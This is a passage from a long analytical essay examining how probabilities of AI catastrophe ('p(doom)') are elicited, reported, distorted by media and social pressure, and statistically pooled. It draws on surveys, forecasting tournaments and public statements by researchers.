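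Lewis defended the use of steps from his own experience as a forecaster, which included chains of up to four. He thinks they help in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a border incident, and thinking through each step lowers the estimate to a more realistic level. That is a good argument for questions where forecasters have seen many incidents and few wars. It is less helpful for AI, because the two sides disagree about whether people overestimate the chance of disaster.

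### Carrying uncertainty through the steps

A single figure for each step doesn't show how unsure people are about that step. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's steps into a probabilistic model, which its authors hope will help people with different views communicate. Alex Bates went further in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 competition on AI risk, and tried to carry the uncertainty about each step through to the final result. Bates posts as Froolow and has a background in health economics.

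Bates asked members of the AI safety community to estimate the probabilities of steps like Carlsmith's, without the 2070 deadline. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. Their direct estimates of the overall risk roughly matched the products of their step estimates, which is evidence against a large multiple-stage fallacy, at least in this group. Bates then took a value for each step from the range of answers, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to get a range of possible risks instead of one number.

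Most of the results were low, because one low value makes the product low. Bates concluded that the risk from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best estimate.

A simpler case shows why the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose disaster requires two steps, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with both values equally likely. There are four equally likely worlds, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four have a risk below 10%, so we probably live in a low-risk world. But our overall chance of disaster is the average of the four risks, by the law of total probability. That average is 25%, and most of it comes from the world with an 81% risk.

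Bates's 1.6% comes from a different average, the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds from all n cases and takes the nth root. In the example, this gives 12.5%, half the true overall chance. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* asked what could justify averaging over possible worlds this way. The method may be useful for combining different people's forecasts, but a person who is unsure which world they live in should use the ordinary average, as the law requires. Bates may well be right that the risk is probably low, but 1.6% is too low an estimate of the overall chance of disaster.

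Drawing each step separately also makes the ordinary average too low. Someone who thinks safe AI is very hard to build will often also think that people will fail to control it, but independent draws mix one person's pessimism about safety with another's optimism about control, which produces too few worlds where everything goes wrong. Carlsmith had noticed that his own attempts at sampling missed some of these correlations. Bates acknowledged that the striking results depend on "quite specific structural assumptions". The most important of these is probably that disaster must follow one fixed chain of steps. If AI could also cause a catastrophe in ways that skip some of the steps, a low probability for one step would no longer guarantee a low risk.

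## Selected groups, public statements and social pressure

Many reviewers of Carlsmith's report study existential risk professionally, and people in that field give higher figures than almost any other group. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25%. The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given a median of 5% for similar outcomes caused by AI within 100 years.

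A figure like this can depend on who chooses to enter the field, whom organisers invite, which guests give a number, and what number they choose to say in front of others.

### A poll of 59 people

The published results cover the 59 people who let the organisers share their answers. The mean answer was 34%. The lowest was 5%, the same as the median AI researcher's, and the highest was 95%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

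The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and any other cause. The 25% therefore overstates the group's p(doom) for AI, though probably not by much, since most of the discussion at the summit was about AI.

Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still have major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another excluded people deliberately handing power to a successor species, possibly AI, that keeps many human values. A third put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their time even now.

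These readings can change an answer a lot. Two people might both give 8% to extinction, 12% to AI seizing control and discarding human values, and 20% to a voluntary handover to AI that keeps those values. If only one of them counts the handover as disempowerment, that person will answer 40% and the other 20%, although their forecasts are the same.

### Careers and invitations

People who think AI is harmless are unlikely to spend their careers preventing AI disasters, and people who expect AGI in 2300 will probably work on something else too. Researchers who care mostly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and go to other conferences. Low estimates are therefore already scarce among AI safety researchers before anyone decides whom to invite.

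AI Impacts' results suggest how much selection could matter. In 2023, 53% of researchers gave less than 10%, so they contributed at most 5.3 points to the overall mean of 16.2%. The mean among the more worried 47% must therefore be between 23% and 34%, and it would be about 32% if the less worried researchers averaged 2%.

The summit's mean was 34%. Counting only the AI Impacts respondents who gave 10% or more would probably produce a similar mean. Selection alone could therefore explain most of the gap between the summit and the survey, although specialist knowledge may also have raised the summit's figures.

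The attendees may still be right. Some of them surely entered the field because they studied the arguments and found them convincing, much as doctors who study smoking tend to think it is dangerous. But if people join a group because they have already reached a conclusion, their agreement about it adds little evidence.

One critic thought the organisers had made the selection worse. The critic said they had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent believers in those ideas, polled them, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

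An organiser agreed that the guests shared an outlook, as one would expect at a meeting about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, though the organiser didn't have full data on this.

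The complaint about the memos applies mainly to a different part of the survey, which asked how to divide money and effort between risks. Several widely read memos promoted work on preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that. A memo is more likely to change someone's priorities for the coming year than to change a probability they have argued about for a decade. The organisers could check this by comparing answers submitted before and after the memos went out.

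The invitation list could have raised or lowered the 25% median. A second critic named five groups with distinct outlooks, and an attendee thought two or three of them were decently represented. Inviting more academic machine-learning researchers would probably have lowered the median, and more campaigners for a pause in AI development would probably have raised it.

### Bensinger's survey of 2021

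An older survey shows how much results can depend on a few of the people invited. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. In both, he asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In one question the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the other it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

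Forty-four people replied. The medians were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. These estimates include outcomes other than extinction, such as a comfortable future that wastes most of its potential.

Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Their mean answer to the second question was 80%, compared with 21% for respondents from OpenAI. Without the five MIRI respondents, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%.

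Another team surveyed an overlapping group in 2020, and its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. That question included deliberate misuse of AI, so the answers should have been higher than those in Bensinger's survey, but they were lower. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Bensinger had also let people write in any number, while the other team offered a list with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. We can't tell from the two surveys how much of the difference came from who responded and how much from the answer format.

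Bensinger ran his survey partly to check a claim he had made in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft report. He had complained there that public summaries understate the risk specialists see. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk at 1% to 10% in 2017, but Bensinger claimed that at least 80% of specialists thought it was above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from the organisations he had in mind (58%) answered the first question with a probability above 10%. Bensinger published the discrepancy and suggested that the field had changed since 2017.

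### People who won't give a number

Public lists of p(doom) figures leave out many sceptics, because sceptics often refuse to give a figure. LeCun has declined to name an exact figure. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, has called extinction "pretty unlikely" without giving a percentage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody should base policy on such forecasts, because too little evidence supports them.

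A few refusals to answer can greatly change a list of published estimates. If ten researchers' real estimates were 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60%, the median would be 3.5%. If the three with the lowest estimates declined to answer, the median of the published figures would be 10%.

Researchers do get very low probabilities when they recruit sceptics and pay them to answer. More than a tenth of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below even David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, which looks bizarre beside the numbers public figures give in interviews. Nobody seems to have polled a gathering of sceptics the way the summit's organisers polled people worried about AI.

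Some people who worry about AI catastrophe also refuse to give a probability. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* collects several complaints about the number from people who take the risk seriously. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, told an interviewer that he wasn't confident in his answer, and that asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than most, avoids forcing his intuitions into such numbers. Refusals therefore remove some high estimates, but they probably remove more low ones, because a person who thinks the whole question is silly has an extra reason not to answer.

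### What Hubinger and Christiano said

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his figure on social media in September 2026, in response to Coxon's resignation. He wrote that he and his colleagues really believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (reproduced in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). The figure is a lower bound, so someone who believes the probability is 60% could have written the same sentence as someone who believes it is 11%.

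News reports soon altered Hubinger's estimate. Maxwell's headline gives a "10% chance", omitting "more than", and the article's opening adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the post. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* keeps the lower bound but omits the date. The worst headline is Chen's (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage. The headline combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline, although the article attributes the figure correctly. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

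Christiano made several statements in November 2026, first in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and then on a podcast. Wells quotes the lectures at length in *Driverless* (2026), and Patel provides a transcript of the podcast in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

| Occasion | Risk of AI takeover | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures | "high risk" | three years | none given |
| Lectures | "something like a coin flip" | three years | development continues as fast as possible |
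| Podcast | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | one year | none given |
| Podcast | "significantly more than a 10% risk" | one year | developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an individual trying to stop the US military. He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition also includes takeovers in which everyone survives.

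The four statements are consistent. A constant risk of about 21% a year compounds to 50% over three years, and 21% is "significantly more" than 10%. Christiano also said that much of the risk comes later in the three years, so the first year's risk could be below 21%.

The phrase "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" gives an order of magnitude. A risk is closer to 10% than to 1% if it is above 5.5%, or above about 3.2% on a logarithmic scale. Constantin (2026) turned the phrase into a point estimate in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and identified Christiano by his board seat, though the article reports that he spoke as a private citizen.

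The subheading of Wells's article is "AI will probably kill most of us". The closest remark Wells quotes is that, for most people in the room, an AI accident is the most likely reason they will die. But the most likely cause of death can have a probability below 50%. If someone has a 30% chance of dying because of AI, 25% from heart disease, 20% from cancer and 25% from everything else, AI is the most likely cause, but they have a 70% chance of dying of something else.

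A table of p(doom) figures could list both Hubinger and Christiano at 10%. They would seem to agree, although one was talking about everyone dying within ten years and the other about losing control within one year. The table would also need a single number for each person, but in 2023 Christiano published several, including 22% for an AI takeover, 11% for a takeover that kills most humans, and 46% for humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He warned that his answer to the same question might be 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another, and that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant digit.

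Listing guesses in a table also makes them look like expert measurements. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Hubinger did write "personally", but people can easily drop that word when they repeat the figure. Gold's objection is a better reason to explain such figures more carefully than to withhold them, since people will also want to know what someone in that job believes.

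### Pressure in both directions

Listeners can infer something about a person from the probability they give. Yudkowsky complains that p(doom) now works as "some sort of weird astrological sign". *Stop talking about p(doom)* calls it a shibboleth, a word that marks the speaker as part of a group, and describes worried people celebrating when someone powerful uses it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's complaint reported often seeing people argue for ignoring anyone whose number was too far from their own. If that is common, people have a reason to stay close to their group's usual figure, whether it is high or low.

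*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the number as a way to start a conversation about someone's reasons, but concedes that it invites "keynesian beauty contests". The economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose, so they pick the faces they expect to be popular rather than the ones they find prettiest. A researcher who gives 10% because respected colleagues say 10% is doing much the same, and the next researcher may then count that answer as further evidence for 10%.

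People might give higher probabilities to show concern, or to make their work or their company seem important. Bensinger acknowledged that his respondents may have known he saw a high risk, and that this could have affected their answers. A forecaster who discussed Carlsmith's report felt uneasy about the social pressure in their circle to accept Soares's argument that Carlsmith's method was biased. Accepting that argument leads to a higher estimate.

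The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or minimised the risk of extinction from AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has played it down more as his company has grown. This doesn't fit very well with critics' frequent suspicion that AI companies advertise danger to make their products seem powerful. A company might want to sound powerful to impress investors, but it also has to reassure customers and regulators.

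There is more testimony about people lowering their numbers. One respondent to the 2020 survey said they were uneasy about reporting their real probabilities because they feared making themselves or their community look weird. They were giving 65% to things they expected reputable colleagues to give 10%. They reported their real figures anyway, in a survey they believed was anonymous. But they later noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI in two conversations with people who might be put off by high ones.

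Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Soares tells similar stories in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At one dinner, he encouraged the other guests to be frank with an elected official, and the boldest worry they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years. Soares also reports that some members of Congress praised his book privately but wouldn't endorse it.

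Both men want people to speak more bluntly, and nobody else can check what they heard in private. Soares admits that his evidence is filtered in some ways. A politician who praises a book over dinner but won't endorse it publicly may be hiding a belief, or may just be polite.

If people usually understate their probabilities in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than signed statements. When one reader compared about 15 estimates, Bensinger's survey ranked fourth highest. But three earlier surveys that were also anonymous produced notably lower figures, so anonymity alone can't explain his result.

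Researchers pay attention to each other's views. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This could be because researchers want to stay in step with their group, or because they sensibly expect a trusted colleague to have a reason for changing their mind.

Almost all of this evidence is indirect. It consists of confessions, anecdotes and comparisons between surveys that differed in several ways at once. It makes it very likely that some social pressure exists, but it can't show whether that pressure usually raises or lowers a stated probability, or whether it does so by one percentage point or twenty.

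### How to detect signalling

The most direct test of social pressure would randomly assign researchers to answer either anonymously or knowing that their names and employers will be published with their answers. Lower answers in the named group would suggest that people want to seem respectable, and higher answers that they want to show concern. The experimenters would need to analyze each employer or community separately, because if staff at AI companies lowered their named answers while campaigners raised theirs, the two groups' averages could be identical even though most people were adjusting their answers for an audience.

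Such a test needs many people because opinions differ widely. With a spread like the one in AI Impacts' survey, reliably detecting a five-point effect would take about 330 people in each group. With the summit's 59 respondents split into two groups, the test would reliably detect only an effect of about 18 points or more.

Survey researchers have a method for questioning people who may not trust a promise of anonymity. Each person privately flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer "yes" whatever they think. If it lands tails, they say truthfully whether they put the risk above 10%. Nobody can then tell for certain what a person who answered "yes" believes, but researchers can still estimate how common the belief is. If 70% of the group answers "yes", about 50 of those 70 points come from people who flipped heads. The other 20 come from the half who flipped tails, so about 40% of that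 half put the risk above 10%.

No published experiment seems to have applied either test to AI researchers' probabilities of catastrophe. The 2022 tournament is a partial substitute, because at least some participants worked with mostly anonymous teammates. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters was large there too, so a wish to impress the public is unlikely to explain all of it. Loyalty to a group could still have influenced participants' answers, even if the group didn't know their names.

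Paying people for accurate forecasts would give them a reason to say what they believe, but nobody would be alive to collect on a correct forecast of extinction. A loan avoids this problem by giving the forecaster money up front. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead in ten years. Ben lends her $100 now, and she repays him in ten years if humanity is still here. Ignoring ordinary interest, she breaks even by promising $111, because she expects to pay it only 90% of the time. The extra $11 amounts to about one percentage point of interest a year, which is too little to show whether she accepted it because of her beliefs or because she needed cash. The test would work better on someone who saw a 50% chance of extinction within three years, since that person should accept an extra 26% a year.

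Researchers could also compare what people say with what they do. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, which is a much bigger sacrifice than posting a number, so his fear is probably sincere. But we can't tell from his resignation whether he puts the risk at 5% or 50%. Hubinger stayed, which is consistent with a figure above 10% if he thinks his work reduces the danger.

The same ambiguity affects the field as a whole. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, yet one observer saw nothing like that level of alarm in machine-learning researchers' public statements. Respondents may have exaggerated in the survey, kept quiet in public, or believed their estimates without letting them affect their work.

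## Whether the numbers can be pooled or compared

Even if no one quoted so far adjusted their figure to suit an audience, the headline medians would still range from 0.38% to 25%. People usually compare these medians and conclude that one group is more worried than another, or average them and treat the result as the best available estimate. Both uses assume that the groups answered the same question.

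### Six headline figures

For each of six medians, the table lists the parts of a complete question. The researchers' figure comes from the version of Grace and colleagues' question with a 100-year deadline. The panel's two figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026.

| Group | Median | Event | Deadline | Condition | Who answered | Format | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
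| AI researchers | 5% | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | none | 655 authors at leading AI venues | survey | 2023 |
| Tournament experts | 3% | AI causes extinction | 2100 | none | about 30 AI specialists | four-month tournament | 2022 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | AI causes extinction | 2100 | none | 88 superforecasters | four-month tournament | 2022 |
| Panel experts, slow progress | 2% | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years | 2100 | slow AI progress to 2030 | economists, policy researchers, computer scientists and others | survey | 2026 |
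| Panel experts, rapid progress | 10% | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years | 2100 | rapid AI progress to 2030 | economists, policy researchers, computer scientists and others | survey | 2026 |
| Summit guests | 25% | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | none | 59 people who work on existential risk | survey | 2026 |

The six figures form 15 pairs, only two of which differ in a single column. The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question under the same rules in the same months, so the eightfold difference between their medians reflects which group was asked. The panel's experts gave estimates for both slow and rapid progress in the same survey, so the fivefold difference between those medians reflects the assumed pace of progress. The other 13 pairs differ in at least three columns.

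The researchers' 5% and the tournament experts' 3% differ in five columns, so their closeness doesn't show that the two groups nearly agree. The researchers' question included disempowerment and allowed about 23 more years, which should raise the answer. The researchers also spent minutes on the survey, rather than the months the tournament experts spent, and answered after the release of ChatGPT. If the tournament's organisers had asked their experts the researchers' question, the median might have been 4% or 15%, and neither study helps much in guessing which.

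Answers to differently worded questions can sometimes be compared if one question covers all the risk in another. AI Impacts gave random groups of researchers three versions of its extinction question, and the median answer to each was at least 5%. The two narrower versions cover only part of the risk in the broadest one, so the researchers as a whole should give the broadest version at least 5% too. This reasoning gives a minimum instead of an average, and it depends on the random assignment. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction sets no minimum for researchers' estimates of extinction or disempowerment, because the two groups are different people.

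Two studies can use the same word in the event column and mean different things by it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged all 24 categories of AI risk more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, and put 18 of the categories above 10% by 2030. The panel's experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 only a 1% chance, even with rapid progress. But the panel's threshold was over 800 million deaths, while the 272 experts counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 2026). Under the 272 experts' definition, a sufficiently expensive wave of cyberattacks would be a catastrophe even if it killed no one.

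Individual statements are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two figures beside Evan Hubinger's "greater than 10%" within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure excludes any chance that regulation or a slowdown prevents the disaster, it doesn't show that he is the most worried of the three.

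### How far apart the members of a group are

A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Six superforecasters and one other participant answered exactly zero. They may have thought extinction was impossible, but more likely they meant that it was too improbable to bother with. Excluding the zeros, the middle 90% of all participants' answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

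The AI experts were closer together on that question, and all but two of the 29 answered between one in a thousand and near-certainty. But for extinction by 2030, the same experts' highest and lowest answers differed by a factor of about ten billion.

These ratios exaggerate the disagreement in one way. A person who says one in 100 billion and a person who says one in a million differ by a factor of 100,000, but both think AI extinction is practically impossible, and few people have any feel for the difference between such small numbers. Their disagreement with the participants who said 10% or more matters more.

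Using ratios or percentage points also changes the date on which the two groups seem to disagree most. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100, so by ratio the groups appear to disagree less about later dates. In percentage points the gap grows, from 0.02 for 2030 to 1.1 for 2050 and 2.6 for 2100.

Wide disagreement in a small group makes its median unreliable too. For the tournament's medians, Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. A rough calculation that treats the groups as independent puts the true ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' between just over 1 and nearly 50. The experts were probably more worried, but the "factor of eight" is a loose estimate. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave a median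 of 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the AI experts' 3%, so knowledge of AI can't be the main thing that separated the tournament's specialists from its superforecasters.

### Four ways to combine five answers

If five people put the risk of the same event at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%, the mean is 12.7% and the median, or middle answer, is 3%.

Dividing each probability by its complement gives odds of roughly 0.0001, 0.004, 0.031, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 1.4 billionths, and the fifth root of that, 0.0169, is the geometric mean of the odds. This converts back to a probability of 0.0169 / 1.0169, or about 1.7%.

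A fourth method is to drop the highest and lowest answers and average the rest, which gives 4.5%. *Too many expert opinions in the bunch*, from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, recommends a more elaborate version of this method for probability forecasts.

The table shows what happens to each result when one person changes their answer.

| Method | Original answers | 50% becomes 90% | 0.01% becomes one in a billion | 0.01% becomes zero |
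|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.7% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Trimmed mean | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 2.6% | 0.17% | 0% |

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which. By the law of total probability, that person should weight each answer by one-fifth and add the results. The most worried person's answer then contributes 10 of the 12.7 percentage points, and the most sceptical person's exact answer barely affects the total.

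The geometric mean of the odds suits someone who sees the five answers as noisy readings of one underlying figure, and thinks people are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low (in odds). Its advantage over the mean is that news that should double everyone's odds also doubles the pooled odds. But a single answer of 0% makes the pooled odds zero, and a single answer of 100% makes them infinite.

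The median uses only the order of the answers. It makes sense for someone who trusts respondents to know roughly whether they are more or less worried than others, but doesn't trust the size of the extreme numbers. Trimming relies on a similar judgement, that the most extreme answers are mostly mistakes.

The choice of method matters even more on the tournament's real data than in the example. When the participants' answers on extinction caused by AI are converted to a yearly risk and the zeros are excluded, the mean is 0.12%, the median is 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.0055%. The mean is about 22 times the geometric mean of odds.

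Leaving out the zeros removes the most sceptical people, but keeping them means choosing a number to replace zero. Replacing the zeros given by seven of the 163 people with a yearly risk of one in a quadrillion, a number none of them gave, would cut the geometric mean by almost two-thirds, from 0.0055% to about 0.0019%.

### What pooling needs in order to work

Pooling makes forecasts more accurate when people answer the same question, know partly different things, and make errors that tend to cancel out. The six headline figures answer different questions, so their average would not estimate the probability of any single event. Within one study, everyone at least gets the same wording, although the summit's guests interpreted "disempowerment" in several ways.

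How much people need to know different things can be put into a formula. If each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then the error of an average of n people has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The error shrinks towards zero as more people join if their errors are uncorrelated, but any positive correlation keeps it from falling below ρσ². Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied 40 panels of experts who had estimated quantities that later became known, such as the size of volcanic eruptions. Where the true value fell within each expert's stated range had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If AI risk forecasters' errors were as closely related, 30 of them would be worth about 2.4 independent forecasters, and 3,000 about 2.6.

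Language models are an extreme case of shared information. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models the AI Impacts extinction question. Their mean answer was 10.2%, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as those of the human researchers. If the models' answers were independent, they would fix the mean to within about 0.6 percentage points. But the models learned from much the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence about the risk, although it is a good measure of what models output.

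Human forecasters have more varied sources, but they also share many. Anyone in the tournament who started from the earlier estimates in the background material repeated part of someone else's guess. According to a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger suggested that an online discussion might have anchored some people who answered his 2021 poll. Averaging can't remove an influence that moves everyone's estimate in the same direction. If many people adjusted from one estimate, averaging also counts that estimate many times.

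The right way to pool answers also depends on how much information people share. Suppose five people all start at 1%, each learns something that doubles the odds, and each says 2%. If they all read the same report, the pooled answer should be 2%. If each found an independent piece of evidence, the same five answers should be pooled to about 24%, because someone who knew all five pieces would double the odds five times.

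Statisticians sometimes correct for this by "extremizing", which usually means moving the pooled probability further from 50%. Researchers at the University of York helped develop a version that also tries to identify small groups of especially well-informed forecasters. But in the example, the usual correction would move 2% towards zero, when separate evidence should raise it. The right direction depends on the probabilities people started with, which for AI catastrophe range from a small fraction of 1% to over 80%, depending on the reference class. The small well-informed group could also be at either end of the range.

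When the answer to a question is known, it is easy to check whether forecasters' errors cancel out. They didn't on the tournament's four tests of AI's abilities. For extinction, nobody can tell whether some estimates are too high and others too low, or whether all are wrong in the same direction.

### A middle that nobody holds

Pooled figures are especially hard to interpret when the estimates form two clusters. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned participants ended with a median of 20%. The mean of the two medians is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to a probability of 1.7%.

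The median for all 22 participants would be worse, because the two least typical people would determine it. No sceptic gave a probability above 2%, and no concerned participant gave one below 2.4%. With 11 people in each group, the overall median is about 2.2%, between the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant. If the institute had recruited 12 concerned participants and 10 sceptics, the median would have been within the concerned group's range.

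Someone who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should hold a credence of about 10%, even though that figure describes neither cluster. That person's equal weighting is a judgement about whom to trust, whereas the collaboration's came from the organisers' decision to recruit equal numbers. Even if nobody changed their mind, a survey with one concerned person for every nine sceptics would give a mean of about 2%, and one with the proportions reversed would give about 18%.

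### Is an average better than a single guess?

One argument for pooling is that the Brier score of the mean forecast can never be worse than the average of the individual scores, even if the forecasts aren't independent. In the five-person example, if the event doesn't happen, the individual scores average 0.052 and the mean forecast scores 0.016. If it does happen, the figures are 0.80 and 0.76. Someone who doesn't know which of the five to believe will therefore do better on average by using the mean than by picking one at random.

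The tournament's results also support pooling, since the group median was much more accurate than a typical individual on the questions that have been scored. AI Impacts argues that policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, and that the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a convincing reason to consult more than one person, but it doesn't make the resulting number reliable.

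The mathematical guarantee made little practical difference in Cooke's panels, where averaging the experts' best guesses was only minimally better than choosing an expert at random. A few estimates were wrong by such enormous factors that the average error kept growing as more forecasts were added, and larger panels tended to do slightly worse. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should ask each expert for a full probability distribution and combine those, and shouldn't combine point estimates at all.

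Some of this doesn't apply to AI catastrophe. Cooke's experts estimated quantities with no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 100%, so one extreme answer can shift the mean only by a limited amount. For a yes-or-no event, a single probability specifies the full distribution, so combining distributions with equal weights is the same as taking the mean of the probabilities. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extreme answers, because a tiny probability can be wrong by a factor of millions.

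The evidence on diversity of opinion is also mixed. UVA Darden warns that diverse opinions can improve an average of point forecasts but harm an average of probabilities, while Cooke finds roughly the reverse. They may be measuring different things, but surveying more kinds of people does not necessarily improve the pooled figure.

Cooke found that the experts who agreed most with the others about the likely range tended to be the better ones on panels that were accurate overall, but the worse ones on inaccurate panels. A consensus on AI risk would therefore be a reason for more confidence in the estimate only if there was already reason to trust the group.

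Cooke's preferred remedy is to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. In 49 of his panels, this reduced the average error from 3.8 times the true value under equal weighting to 2.2 times. Weighting the tournament's participants this way would probably barely change the pooled figure, since their accuracy had no clear relationship with their estimates of existential risk.

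### Comparisons that survive a bad scale

Even if every stated probability is inflated by the same proportion, it is still possible to compare two groups' answers, or to check whether one group's answers have risen over time. If the tournament's form doubled everyone's answer, for example, the experts' median would still be about eight times the superforecasters'.

Comparing superforecasters' probabilities with AI researchers' works only if the question format distorts both groups' answers in the same way. Superforecasters have much more practice with small probabilities than most AI researchers, so a form that asks for percentages might inflate the researchers' answers more. Randomly assigning half of each group to one format and half to another would show whether the ratio between the groups' answers stays the same, even if neither format gives accurate numbers.

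Changes within one panel are safer to interpret because each person's answers are compared with their own earlier ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters' answers rose by about 0.4 points. New wording or new members can't have caused that rise, but some of it could have come from people understanding the scale differently the second time or from less interested members dropping out.

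Repeating the panel's 2026 questions about slow and rapid progress would be even more informative. If the median for a catastrophe by 2100 rose in both scenarios, the panelists would now see AI itself as more dangerous, or society as less able to cope with it. If their overall estimate rose while both conditional estimates stayed the same, the main reason would be that they now expected faster progress. The panel would also need to give an overall probability each time, and the published 2026 results don't include one.

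## Whether the numbers should guide decisions

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even if nobody can pool the estimates into one reliable number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base those decisions on estimates of extinction risk at all. They don't object to academics or companies using such forecasts, but they think a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that restricts the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk of extinction should explain to the people who lose out where the 10% came from.

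A forecaster could justify a probability of AI catastrophe by pointing to past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three justifications fail.

### Past cases, theories and track records

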